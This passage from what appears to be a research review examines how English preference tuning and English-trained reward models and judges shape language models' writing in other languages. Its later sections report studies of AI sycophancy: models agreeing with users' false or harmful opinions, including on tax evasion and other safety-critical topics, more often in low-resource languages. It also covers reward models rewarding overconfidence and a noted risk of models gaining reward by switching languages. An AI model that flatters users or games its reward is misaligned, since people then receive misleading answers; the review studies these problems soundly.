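Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, had measured the problem earlier without a classifier. They asked six instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families to describe 3,722 topics in English, French and Chinese, and compared the results with Wikipedia text in each language. For vocabulary they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

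$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

$P$ and $Q$ are the word frequencies of the human and model texts, $M$ is their average, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another. The result is zero if the human and model texts use each word equally often. Human texts also differ among themselves, so Guo and colleagues compared random groups of human texts with each other as a baseline.

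| Language | Human against human | Six models against human |
|---|---|---|
| English | 23.1% | 23.3% to 30.4% |
| French | 24.3% | 28.7% to 38.4% |
| Chinese | 25.9% | 33.3% to 41.0% |

The best model's English vocabulary was almost within the human range. No model came that close in French or Chinese.

For syntax, they turned each sentence into a tree of grammatical relations and counted the substructures that each pair of trees had in common. The distance between the two sets of sentences is then

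$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{K}_{hh} + \overline{K}_{mm} - 2\,\overline{K}_{hm}$$

where the three terms are the average similarity among human sentences, among model sentences, and between the two groups. By this measure, every model was far from human writing even in English, with distances of 13.6% to 22.2% against a reference of 3.5%. A large distance is therefore not evidence of an English accent by itself.

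The better evidence is the direction of the shift. Llama 3.1's Chinese sentences were closer in structure to human English than to human Chinese. The researchers illustrate this with patterns that are common in English and rare in Chinese, counted per 40,000 word sequences:

| Pattern | Human English | Llama's Chinese | Human Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective, "and", adjective | 37 | 22 | 4 |
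| Pronoun, passive marker, verb ("he was named") | 175 | 56 | 10 |
| Preposition, determiner, noun, preposition | 300 | 22 | 3 |

Guo and colleagues also tried to correct the accent with DPO. The chosen answers were Chinese originals, and the rejected ones were the same answers translated into English and back. In question answering, training on pairs made with Llama's own translations reduced the syntactic distance between Llama 3.1's output and human writing from 12.2% to 9.4%, but left its vocabulary almost unchanged. In essays, the same method barely changed the syntax, and the vocabulary moved slightly further from human writing. Preference tuning can therefore weaken an English accent when natural Chinese is the preferred answer.

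### English meanings in foreign words

Interference can also affect what a word means. In *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs*, Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag (2026) translated 100 English words, each with many senses, into nine languages. They asked 16 models for five meanings of each translated word, with example sentences. A judge model then checked the meanings against a dictionary of the target language.

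The share of invalid meanings ranged from 20% for the best model to 41% for the worst. To find out how many came from English, the researchers translated the rejected meanings from Llama models into English and checked them against an English dictionary. About 70% were valid in English.

One of their examples is the German *Rutsch*, a translation of "slip" that refers to sliding. GPT-4o also gave it the meaning of getting something easily, with the sentence *Er bekam den Job mit einem Rutsch* ("He got the job with a slip"). Badanin and colleagues attribute this to English uses such as "it slipped through", but the German phrase *in einem Rutsch*, "in one go", may also have influenced the model's sentence. A clearer case is *Ladung*, which can mean an electrical charge or a cargo. Llama 3.3 used it for a teacher's duty to teach, a sense that the English "charge" has but *Ladung* does not.

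The error rates don't reflect normal writing, since a model that must supply five meanings will invent some when a word has only two. The judge also agreed with native speakers only 77% of the time. But the errors show interference in its plainest form. Nobody would have rewarded "the teacher's cargo", so preference tuning is a poor explanation for it.

### Learning literal wording from translations

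English could influence other languages through the representations that languages share inside a model, or through translated text in the training data. In *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026), Kunz tested the second route in reverse, looking at how other languages influence English. She trained small models on English text translated from 24 languages and tested them on English grammar. With a gigabyte of text, a model trained on original English got 75.4% right, compared with 74.4% for one trained on translations from Swedish and 70.9% for one trained on translations from Arabic. Scores were higher when the source language resembled English, so models do pick up traces of languages that were absent from their training data.

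Supervised fine-tuning can have the same effect. In *Lost in Literalism*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had professional translators inspect examples used to train translation models. In 40.4% of the English-Chinese examples and 34.2% of the German-English ones, more than a fifth of the text was unnaturally literal.

When GPT-4 polished its own translations, the share with substantial translationese fell from 43% to 25%. The researchers then had GPT-4 polish the training examples and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on them. Translators ranked the resulting Llama model's translations as more natural than those of a model trained on the original examples. Replacing the originals with GPT-4's direct translations helped much less, so the polishing mattered more than learning from a stronger model. But these results are all about translation, and a model may write less literally when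 it has no English sentence to follow.

### What each explanation predicts

English interference and carried-over preference make different predictions about a habit in another language:

| | English interference | Carried-over preference |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Literal renderings, English syntax or English word senses | Natural in the language |
| What the model overuses | English patterns of any kind | Rhetorical moves that raters favoured in English |
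| Base model | Already shows the habit | Shows little or no excess |
| From base to tuned model | Little change | A clear rise |

The favoured Korean words and the Mandarin *bushi X, ershi Y* are natural in their languages, which fits carried-over preference better than literal translation. But natural wording doesn't rule out interference from English, which can also affect how often a word or construction appears. The low frequency of *auch* in model-written German is a trace of English, though no word is wrong, and a Chinese passive can be correct but too frequent. A model might likewise overuse a correct German construction because its equivalent is common in English.

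Comparing a base model with its tuned version is therefore the more important test. However, the *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* warns that recent base models may have learned from chatbot text.

### Three invented German sentences

The following sentences are invented to show how the test works:

| Invented sentence | Intended meaning | Wording | Favoured rhetorical move |
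|---|---|---|---|
| *Sie nahm einen Blick auf die Zahlen.* | She took a look at the figures. | Literal | None |
| *Entscheidend ist nicht der Preis, sondern die Qualität.* | What matters is not the price but the quality. | Natural | "Not X but Y" |
| *Es ist wichtig zu notieren, dass die Preise schwanken.* | It is important to note that prices fluctuate. | Literal | Announcing importance |

The sentence about the figures points to interference. Germans "throw" a look (*einen Blick werfen*), so *nahm* copies the English "took". The sentence has no rhetorical effect that a rater might have rewarded, and a base model with weak German could easily produce it.

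The sentence about quality is the kind that a carried-over preference would produce. The model used *sondern*, which German requires when a correction follows a negation. A word-for-word translation might have used *aber*, the usual word for "but". However, German authors write such sentences too, so this example would count as evidence only if the tuned model used the construction more often than both human writers and the base model.

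The sentence about prices fits both explanations. It uses *notieren*, which means to write something down, as if it had the broader sense of the English "note". "It is important to note" is also a familiar chatbot phrase. An English-tuned model may have written it in an example answer, a translation program may have turned the answer into clumsy German, and a later model may have learned the phrase from that translation. In that case, the phrase would be frequent because of English tuning but worded wrongly because of translation.

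### How translated tuning data blurs the line

If developers tune a model on translated answers, interference can increase after the base stage, and under the simple version of the test, that increase would count as a sign of preference tuning. Kunz (2026), in *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly — and Forgotten Quickly*, observed this in Swedish. She gave models pairs of sentences, such as *Låt oss ta en titt*, a literal "let us take a look", and the more idiomatic *Kom så kollar vi*, and recorded which one each model found more probable. The preference for idiomatic Swedish grew slowly during pretraining. When she then fine-tuned the models on instructions machine-translated from English, that preference fell sharply and early, while their scores for grammar and word choice declined only slightly.

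Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann compared released base models with their tuned versions on two sets of text pairs. One contrasts machine-translated film subtitles with a native speaker's alternatives, and the other is a filtered selection from a book about English influence on Swedish. The table shows how often five of their eight model pairs preferred the idiomatic version.

| Model | Subtitles, base | Subtitles, tuned | Book, base | Book, tuned |
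|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 47.8% | 49.8% | 56.7% | 59.0% |
| AI Sweden's Llama 3 8B | 56.7% | 52.8% | 81.3% | 59.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 49.7% | 46.0% | 63.4% | 51.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 52.5% | 54.8% | 66.9% | 56.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.3% | 58.3% | 71.1% | 59.9% |

On the subtitles, the base models showed almost no preference between literal and idiomatic Swedish, as we would expect if the interference came from pretraining. Part of the reason may be that translations use more conventional wording, which is easier for models to predict. Tuning had no consistent effect. It raised the preference for idiomatic subtitles in six of the eight model pairs, and lowered the preference for the book's idiomatic sentences in six. Most of the changes are small, and the filtered book set has only about 100 to 130 sentence pairs. The exception is the model that AI Sweden had trained further on Scandinavian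 text, which had by far the strongest preference for the book's idiomatic sentences before tuning and lost most of it afterward.

One can test whether such losses come from translated answers or from preference training itself by starting from a single base model and varying only the tuning. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2026) did this in Norwegian. One version was fine-tuned on English example answers translated into Norwegian. The other had brief supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 English conversations, then reinforcement learning in which it wrote its own Norwegian answers and an LLM judge scored them. Five native speakers compared the two for fluency, and the version trained on its own answers won 67.5% of the comparisons, counting ties as half a win.

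The judge's Norwegian was much worse than that of the model it trained. Across eight judges, the judge's fluency had almost no correlation with the resulting model's fluency (r = 0.07). But translating the 1,000 English conversations before the first round of SFT lowered the final fluency score from 94.2 to 91.0. Training for four passes over the English originals instead of one also lowered it, to 92.8, so English tuning may weaken fluency slightly even without translations.

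In this experiment, literal wording came mainly from translated answers, while optimising for a judge's preferences did little harm to the model's Norwegian. But Samuel and colleagues measured only fluency. If preferences carry over from English, a model might learn to use the Norwegian "not X but Y" in every answer, and it could still sound native.

Better translation makes the two explanations harder to tell apart. An annotator judged about 40% of GPT-5's Swedish subtitles as acceptable as the human alternatives and another 6% better. If a developer fine-tunes a model on chatbot answers translated this well, the model could pick up the chatbot's rhetorical habits in natural Swedish. Its writing would then match every prediction for carried-over preference, and no analysis of that writing could show that the model had learned the habits from Swedish text.

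## Reward models and judges that score other languages

English judgements can also shape a model's writing in other languages through the grader. In the Norwegian experiment by Samuel and colleagues, for example, an LLM judge decided which of the model's own Norwegian answers to reinforce. If such a judge has learned from English comparisons to favour a certain figure of speech, the model can pick it up from Norwegian text, without training on any English preference pairs.

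A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single score instead of predicting the next token. It can score text in any language the underlying model can process.

### How well English verdicts transfer

In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) trained reward models on pairs of English answers from three Reddit forums, using a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They machine-translated the pairs into Korean, Thai and Chinese and measured how often each reward model picked the answer Reddit users preferred. The table gives averages over the three forums, and guessing would score 50%.

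| Training | Korean | Thai | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the language model only received a prompt) | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| English preferences | 61% | 63% | 63% |
| The same kind of preferences, translated | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| English preferences plus unlabelled text in the language | 66% | 66% | 66% |

On individual forums, accuracy after English training ranged from 57% to 68%. Even training in the target language never got above 69%, so these preferences are hard to predict in any language. On average, English training improved on prompting by about 60% as much as target-language training did.

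Wu and Choudhury's method, in the last row, trains the model to represent text in the target language more like English text. It closed the gap without adding any judgements in that language. The English-trained models therefore seem to have fallen short mainly because they did not detect in Korean or Thai the qualities they had learned to reward in English.

The taste in question is that of the Reddit users, since the translated pairs kept the original verdicts. Korean readers might have chosen differently.

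Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, found that English training can even beat training in the target language. They trained reward models with 3 billion parameters on 86,000 English pairs or on machine translations of the same pairs, then tested them on a translated benchmark. The English-trained models had higher average accuracy in all four languages, by 2.6 to 6.0 percentage points, but their advantage depended heavily on the type of question:

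| Language | Chat, Llama | Chat, Qwen | Reasoning, Llama | Reasoning, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +7.2 | +2.0 | +6.9 | +5.4 |
| Italian | +7.6 | +6.1 | +9.4 | +3.2 |
| Korean | +0.2 | +2.3 | +12.9 | +12.2 |
| Chinese | −14.0 | −11.1 | +26.7 | +16.9 |

Reasoning questions, which cover mathematics and programming, are a weak test of taste. On the chat questions, English training helped in Spanish and Italian and made little difference in Korean. In Chinese, the English-trained models picked the right answer only 55% and 59% of the time.

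Hong and colleagues then used the English-trained reward model to grade answers in other languages. They had Qwen 2.5 7B write four answers to each of 10,000 translated prompts, then tuned it with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Its win rate rose in every language, by up to 9.3 points in Spanish, and was at least as high as with a grader trained in the target language. Zhang and colleagues used an English-trained reward model in much the same way in *CROCO*. The indirect route is practical, so developers have good reason to use it.

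LLM judges lose less accuracy outside English than trained reward models do. In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated a benchmark into 23 languages and found that accuracy dropped by an average of 3% for judges and more than 8% for trained reward models. On chat questions, GPT-4 Turbo lost 1.6 points, while a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B lost 20.8. Graders also sometimes preferred a different answer when the same pair appeared in another language, and most of these disagreements occurred in chat, where style matters most.

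This instability also affects the earlier results for the Mandarin "not X but Y". ArmoRM and OffsetBias, two of the reward models that Peng and colleagues tested on it, score about 90% on the English benchmark used by Hong and colleagues but only 70% and 73% on its Chinese translation, so the scores they gave the Mandarin construction may be partly noise.

Accuracy, like a win rate, doesn't identify the traits that a grader rewards. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) tested whether individual words matter less when a reward model scores a language it was not trained on. They predicted the scores of summaries in six languages from word counts alone. The counts explained 65% of the variation when a reward model scored its own language and 63% when it scored another. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model writing Spanish cannot exploit the words that an English reward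 model scores highly, because it rarely uses them. That would make scoring across languages less likely to spread single words, but the difference is tiny, and the argument doesn't apply if the reward model also scores the words' translations highly.

### Length and markdown in HelpSteer3

For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues trained two reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3, one on the English part of the data (about 32,000 comparisons) and the other on about 8,000 comparisons in 13 other languages. They then tested both models on RM-Bench, an English benchmark that presents correct and incorrect answers in short, long and formatted versions. The table shows how often each model scored the correct answer higher.

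| Correct answer | Incorrect answer | English-trained | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Short | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| Short | Long | 59.8% | 78.3% |
| Long | Long | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Long | Long, with markdown | 75.8% | 79.8% |

The English-trained and multilingual models did equally well when both answers were short, although the multilingual one was trained on no English comparisons. Its training on Chinese, Korean or French judgements evidently carried over to English, though Llama's earlier training must have helped. But when the incorrect answer was longer, the English-trained model's score fell by 24.8 points and the multilingual model's by only 6.4. Markdown lowered their scores by 7.5 and 4.0 points, respectively.

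The two sets of comparisons differ in their annotators, prompts and tasks as well as their language, so language may not be the reason that English judgements appear to teach a preference for length and the others do not. Wang and colleagues trained further models that help to narrow down the cause. In the next table, "easy" pairs are those where the correct answer is longer or has more formatting, and "hard" pairs are those where the incorrect one does. A larger gap between the easy and hard scores means that style sways the model more.

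| Training data | Easy | Hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | 86.5% | 80.0% | 6.5 |
| HelpSteer3, science and technology | 90.6% | 70.1% | 20.5 |
| HelpSteer3, general | 90.4% | 67.5% | 22.9 |
| HelpSteer2 (an earlier English dataset) | 91.0% | 64.5% | 26.5 |
| HelpSteer3, code | 94.0% | 52.2% | 41.8 |

Annotators of the code data were told to consider comments and coding style, which may account for the very large gap in that row. But the general and scientific data, which contain no code, also produced gaps above 20 points, so the code data cannot be the whole explanation.

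The source of the prompts does not convincingly explain the smaller gap in the multilingual data either. Those prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of early ChatGPT conversations, and the annotators often judged the two answers nearly equal. Both are also true of HelpSteer2, whose gap is four times as large.

The remaining possible explanations are the annotators and the language, and the data cannot separate them. Scale AI supplied the annotators for the English parts, and more than half of those who judged general questions were in the United States. A different company, Translated, supplied the multilingual annotators, who lived in dozens of countries and may have cared less about length. Language could also matter indirectly, because annotators may have judged some pairs on language errors that they would have judged on length in English. The answers came from models that were popular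 in 2024, some of them small, and the multilingual annotators had instructions to penalise answers in the wrong language. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having the same bilingual annotators judge the same pairs in both languages.

RM-Bench is in English, so this comparison doesn't show that the English-trained model would favour length as strongly in Korean. But the English-tuned model that Yang and colleagues used as a grader favoured longer answers in other languages, so some of the effect would probably carry over.

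### English answers win, but Hindi answers score higher

Graders can also favour answers in a particular language. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, gave LLM judges 11,478 questions in 15 languages, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. When one answer was in English and the other was not, most judges favoured the English one if the question was also in English, despite instructions to ignore language. If the question was in the other language, the result depended on the judge. Aya Expanse still preferred English answers almost everywhere, while M-Prometheus, a model built for multilingual judging, usually preferred the non-English ones.

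Familiarity explains part of this. Judges tended to prefer answers that were more predictable to them, but the correlation between preference and unpredictability was modest (about −0.3 to −0.4). Language still mattered after adjusting for predictability, especially in low-resource languages such as Yoruba. When both answers were in the same language, judges were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where two of the models performed close to chance.

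Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, where LLM judges and trained reward models scored one answer at a time. They used the M-RewardBench translations, so the content was the same in every language. The LLM judges gave Hindi and Hebrew answers about half a point more on a five-point scale than Italian or French ones. The reward models gave English the lowest scores and tended to give higher scores to languages with less web text (rank correlation −0.81).

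In one example, a reward model scored an answer about free speech at −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, but ranked it below a better answer in both languages.

There is less agreement about the direction of this bias than about its existence. Zhou, Luo and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges gave lower scores to low-resource languages. Zhou, Resck and colleagues describe the translations as professional human work, whereas Gureja and colleagues say they used Google Translate and then had people check and filter the results. Translation errors could therefore explain some of the differences, though errors should not normally raise a score.

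### Level bias and ranking bias

Much of this bias cancels out when DPO compares answers within one language, as Zhang and colleagues argued for the reward model in *CROCO*. Suppose that a grader's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ in language $L$ is

$$r_L(x,y) = q(x,y) + b_L + w_L\,h(y)$$

Here $q$ is the quality of the answer, and $b_L$ is a fixed amount that the grader adds to every score in language $L$. The indicator $h(y)$ is 1 if the answer contains a certain rhetorical figure and 0 otherwise, and $w_L$ is the bonus for that figure. A nonzero $b_L$ biases the level of the scores, while a nonzero $w_L$ is a bias that can change the ranking.

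For two answers in the same language, the difference in scores is

$$r_L(x,y_1) - r_L(x,y_2) = q(x,y_1) - q(x,y_2) + w_L\,[h(y_1) - h(y_2)]$$

and $b_L$ has disappeared. Take two invented Hindi answers, a plain one with a quality of 3.0 and one with the figure and a quality of 2.9:

| Grader | Plain answer | Answer with the figure | Chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 3.0 | 2.9 | Plain |
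| Level bias, $b_L = 0.5$ | 3.5 | 3.4 | Plain |
| Ranking bias, $w_L = 0.3$ | 3.0 | 3.2 | With the figure |

The level bias leaves the training pair unchanged, but the ranking bias reverses it, so DPO makes the figure more likely. If quality differences between such answers average zero and have a standard deviation of 1, even a small bonus of 0.3 for the figure raises the win rate of the answer containing it from 50% to about 62%.

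Level bias matters when scores from different languages are compared with each other or with a single cut-off. In a mixed pair, the weaker Hindi answer with 3.4 would beat an English answer with 3.0, and DPO would train the model to prefer Hindi. A developer who kept every answer above 3.2 as an SFT example would keep both Hindi answers and neither of their English equivalents. Zhou, Resck and colleagues found that with a single cut-off at the median score, acceptance rates differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points. They also warn that in reinforcement learning a model might raise its reward just by switching languages.

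Real graders have both kinds of bias. After allowing for each language's average, Zhou, Resck and colleagues found that 18.8% of the variance in scores came from particular answers scoring relatively better in one language than in another. Unlike differences in the averages, this variation can change a ranking, though some of it may reflect the quality of individual translations.

Rankings can also be wrong without favouring any style. *Lost in Translation* (2026) tested judges that assess answers about images and found that the order of the answers influenced them more outside English. For the InternVL-3.5 family, measured position bias rose from 15.8 to 31.2. If the order is random, such errors weaken the training signal but do not teach the model to use a particular phrase.

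### Whether graders reward the same figure in several languages

The important quantity for rhetorical habits is $w_L$, but no study discussed here compares it across languages for any figure of speech. Research on reward models' stylistic biases has mostly covered features that are easy to count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, examines length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text.

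*One Bias After Another* (2026) examined whether reward models favour text that resembles the output of particular language models. Such resemblance accounted for only about 1% of the variation in their rankings on average, but for 4% to 16% with some language models. A reward model with this preference could reward many chatbot habits at once, without a separate preference for each.

In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) altered answers about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures. Some edits changed the central cultural fact, while others only rephrased the answer, removed a mention of the culture or changed the language. The best reward models' scores changed most when the facts changed, while the weaker models' scores changed more with the superficial edits. Wording can therefore affect a weak reward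 model's scores, but the edits did not add or remove any particular rhetorical figure.

Peng and colleagues tested a single rhetorical figure in isolation and found that several graders favoured it, but they tested only Mandarin. Without the same graders' scores for matched English sentences, we can't tell whether this preference carried over from English or was learned from Chinese text.

A direct test would need native speakers to write matched answers of equal length in English, Korean and Spanish, with and without the rhetorical figure. A dozen or more model graders would score them. Because the spread of scores differs between languages, the score difference between the two versions would have to be divided by the spread of that grader's scores in that language. If the preference comes from English, the graders that reward the figure most in English should also reward it most in Korean.

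Even then, a grader could have acquired the same preference in both languages from pretraining. To rule that out, researchers could train one reward model on edited English pairs and another on unedited pairs, as described earlier for chat models, and check whether the second gives the Korean figure a larger bonus.

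## Sycophancy and overconfidence across languages

Sycophancy and overconfidence are stances, so a model can express them in whatever words suit the language. A grader that rewards agreement could make a model more agreeable in Korean without making any particular Korean phrase more common. Sycophancy is also more strongly linked to preference tuning than any other English habit, so it is a good test of carry-over.

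### How tuning rewards agreement and confidence in English

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference tuning makes a model agree with users' false beliefs more often. Suppose that before tuning the model agrees with probability $p$ and otherwise corrects the user. If tuning reaches its optimum, this probability changes by

$$\Delta p = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

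Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing answers, $m_0$ is the average over correcting answers, and $Z$ is the average over all answers, with reward $r$ and $\beta$ as in the earlier formula for the optimally tuned model. Tuning makes agreement more common if $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the model is nearly certain to answer one way, so tuning can change the rate of agreement most when the model is undecided.

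Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. They had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question and scored them with open reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, and the correcting answers scored higher for the rest. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. The more answers it wrote, the more often the chosen answer agreed with the user on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and the less often it did on the others.

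*ELEPHANT*, a benchmark of "social sycophancy", measures how far models protect a user's self-image rather than whether they agree with false claims. When users asked for advice, the 11 models tested protected their self-image 45 percentage points more often than people did. *ELEPHANT* also found that preference datasets reward this behaviour.

Overconfidence has a similar origin. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, added random confidence scores to the end of existing answers, giving one copy of each answer a score of 7 to 10 and another a score of 0 to 3. Reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, whether the answer was good or bad. On a test of common-sense questions, two tuned models, one trained with reinforcement learning and the other with DPO, also stated high confidence more often than the SFT models they came from. This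 comparison isolates the preference stage, which few studies of verbal habits do, although a numerical score is not the same as confident wording.

### Agreement in 38 languages

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement with users' opinions in six chat models with 7 to 24 billion parameters. The researchers wrote prompts on 33 topics in which a user states an opinion and invites the model to agree, then machine-translated them into 37 other languages. They used 150 prompts per topic and language, for a total of 1,128,600 tests across the six models.

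The models did not write any answers. Each prompt came with two fixed replies, one that agreed and one that disagreed, declined or stayed neutral. In one example, the user plans to evade taxes through an offshore company and asks whether taxation isn't basically theft. The agreeing reply calls this a strategy of smart people, and the other calls it tax fraud. For each reply $y$ to a prompt $x$, the researchers divided the reply's log-probability by its number of tokens, $|y|$, which gives an average per token:

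$$\text{average}(y) = \frac{\log P(y\mid x)}{|y|}$$

A test result counts as sycophantic if the agreeing reply has the higher average. This method avoids the need to judge broken sentences in languages a model writes badly.

Shah and colleagues classed 19 of the languages as high-resource, 14 as low-resource and five as "zero-shot". The zero-shot languages (Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia) are almost absent from instruction-tuning data.

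| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

All six models agreed more in the zero-shot languages than in the high-resource ones, by 11 to 36 percentage points. In the low-resource languages, four models agreed 7 to 25 points more than in the high-resource ones. Gemma 3 agreed only 0.8 points more, and Sarvam-M, a model specialised in Indian languages, agreed slightly less. Shah and colleagues attribute these last two results to the models' training in South Asian languages, which make up 11 of the 14 low-resource languages.

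The models were no more resistant to sycophancy on dangerous topics. Four of the 33 topics were safety-critical: illegal activities, substance use, revenge and mental health treatment. In Qwen, the gap between zero-shot and high-resource languages was 19.8 points on these topics and 18.2 on neutral ones such as entertainment. In Mistral, the gaps were 28.8 and 29.0 points. Several models preferred the agreeing reply on more than 70% of safety-critical prompts in languages such as Khmer and Lao.

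Shah and colleagues attribute much of the increase to tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. A tokenizer's "fertility" is the average number of tokens it produces per word. They argue that when a tokenizer breaks Lao words into many small pieces, the model represents their meaning poorly and fails to apply what it learned about disagreeing. Fertility correlated strongly with agreement in general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen, but not in Gemma 3 or Sarvam-M.

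This is a correlation, although Shah and colleagues call it causal evidence. Languages with high fertility also have little training text, and either could be the cause. The measure also counts any text between two spaces as one word. Khmer, Lao and Burmese, three of the five zero-shot languages, do not normally put spaces between words, so the measure may exaggerate their fertility. Shah and colleagues also report that adding language family and script to a statistical model explains much more of the variation than resource level alone. But the 38 languages belong to 10 families and use 18 scripts, and adding so many categories would improve the fit considerably even if neither family nor script mattered.

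### Topics and culture

Models may also agree with different opinions in different languages. Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, tested three models from 2024 on 353 opinions from tweets about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism. They told each model that a friend of the user held the opinion and asked for the model's stance. GPT-4o translated the prompts and classified the replies as agreeing, disagreeing or neutral. The table shows how often each model agreed.

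| Language | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3% | 18% | 11% |
| Portuguese | 6% | 10% | 2% |
| Spanish | 4% | 25% | 35% |
| French | 12% | 18% | 43% |
| Chinese | 8% | 18% | 43% |
| Arabic | 21% | 45% | 36% |

All three models agreed more in Arabic than in English. But Gemini also disagreed with 55% of the opinions in Arabic, so it was neutral less often than in any other language. The difference between its rates in Spanish and Portuguese is hard to explain by carry-over from English, because models represent these two closely related languages similarly. The wording of the question may be a cause, since each language had only one template.

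The model agreed with some opinions in only one language. Those it agreed with only in Arabic were mostly against feminism or abortion, and those it agreed with only in Chinese were mostly against feminism or abortion or in favour of atheism. A sycophantic model would also agree with the opposite opinions if a user held them, so this one-sided agreement is better evidence of the influence of views in Arabic or Chinese pretraining text than of sycophancy. The opinions also belonged to a friend, so agreeing with them would do less to please the user.

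The content of the prompt can matter more than its language. *Extending Beacon to Hindi* (2026) found four models more sycophantic in Hindi than in English, three of them by a statistically significant margin. The difference was largest when users asked for advice. The Hindi prompts were cultural adaptations of the English ones. When the researchers gave one model literal translations instead, its sycophancy stayed near the English level, though that comparison has a wide margin of error. Cultural adaptation can't explain the high rates in Khmer and Lao, because Shah and colleagues translated their prompts directly.

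### Why agreement rises where transfer is weak

If sycophancy simply carried over from English, it should be weaker in languages that a model represents less like English. In the linear toy model, only a fifth of the effect of English training carried over when the cosine was 0.2. Yet all six models agreed most in the languages with the least training data. There are at least three possible explanations.

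**The habit of agreeing with users may carry over into other languages without the training that corrects it.** Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and, increasingly, to contradict users who are wrong. If this training is mostly in English, it may have little effect in Khmer, just as refusal transfers poorly to other low-resource languages. Many of the non-agreeing replies that Shah and colleagues used were refusals, which fits this explanation. The results for Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M fit it too, since both models resisted agreement in the low-resource languages that their training had emphasised.

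This explanation leaves open why agreement would carry over to Khmer when its correction does not. Agreement may come from the base model, which may already favour "yes" after "don't you agree", rather than from preference tuning. Shah and colleagues suggest that models fall back on a "base tendency" to agree. In that case, English tuning reduced agreement in English rather than creating it, and the Khmer results mostly show how models behaved before tuning. Only tests on base models could show whether this is true.

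In *Learning Multilingual Agentic Policy to Control Sycophancy*, Ranaldi and Pucci (2026) trained models to choose explicitly between asking the user for clarification, going along with them and contradicting them. The reward penalised agreement with misleading hints. They report less sycophancy across 11 languages, often with better accuracy. Showing that such an improvement carries over from English would require training in English only.

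**The model lacks the knowledge to correct the user.** One user in the study by Shah and colleagues has started eating only meat and suggests that most plants are toxic to people. A model can reject this in English because its training data includes plenty of English text about diet, but it may not be able to draw on that knowledge in Lao. It would then have little basis for choosing to correct the user over agreeing.

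Gaps in a model's knowledge can also strengthen the effect of preference tuning, because of the factor $p(1-p)$ in the formula from Shapira and colleagues. In an invented example, the model has learned the answer in English and agrees with a false claim 5% of the time before tuning. Tuning doubles the odds of agreement, which raises the rate to 9.5%. In Lao, the model is unsure and agrees 40% of the time before tuning. Only half of the effect carries over on the log-odds scale, so the odds grow by a factor of 1.41, but the rate rises to 48.5%. That is an increase of 8.5 points, compared with 4.5 in English. A higher rate in low-resource languages therefore doesn't rule out carry-over.

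**The model does not understand the prompt.** With two fixed replies, a model that understood nothing and chose at random would pick the agreeing one about half the time. Suppose that a model understands a share $u$ of the prompts and agrees with a proportion $s$ of those. Its measured rate is then

$$u\,s + \frac{1-u}{2}$$

With $s$ set to its high-resource rate of 26.3%, Qwen would reach its zero-shot rate of 45.2% if it understood only a fifth of the prompts. For Llama, the share understood would be 57%. Neither model's willingness to agree would have to change.

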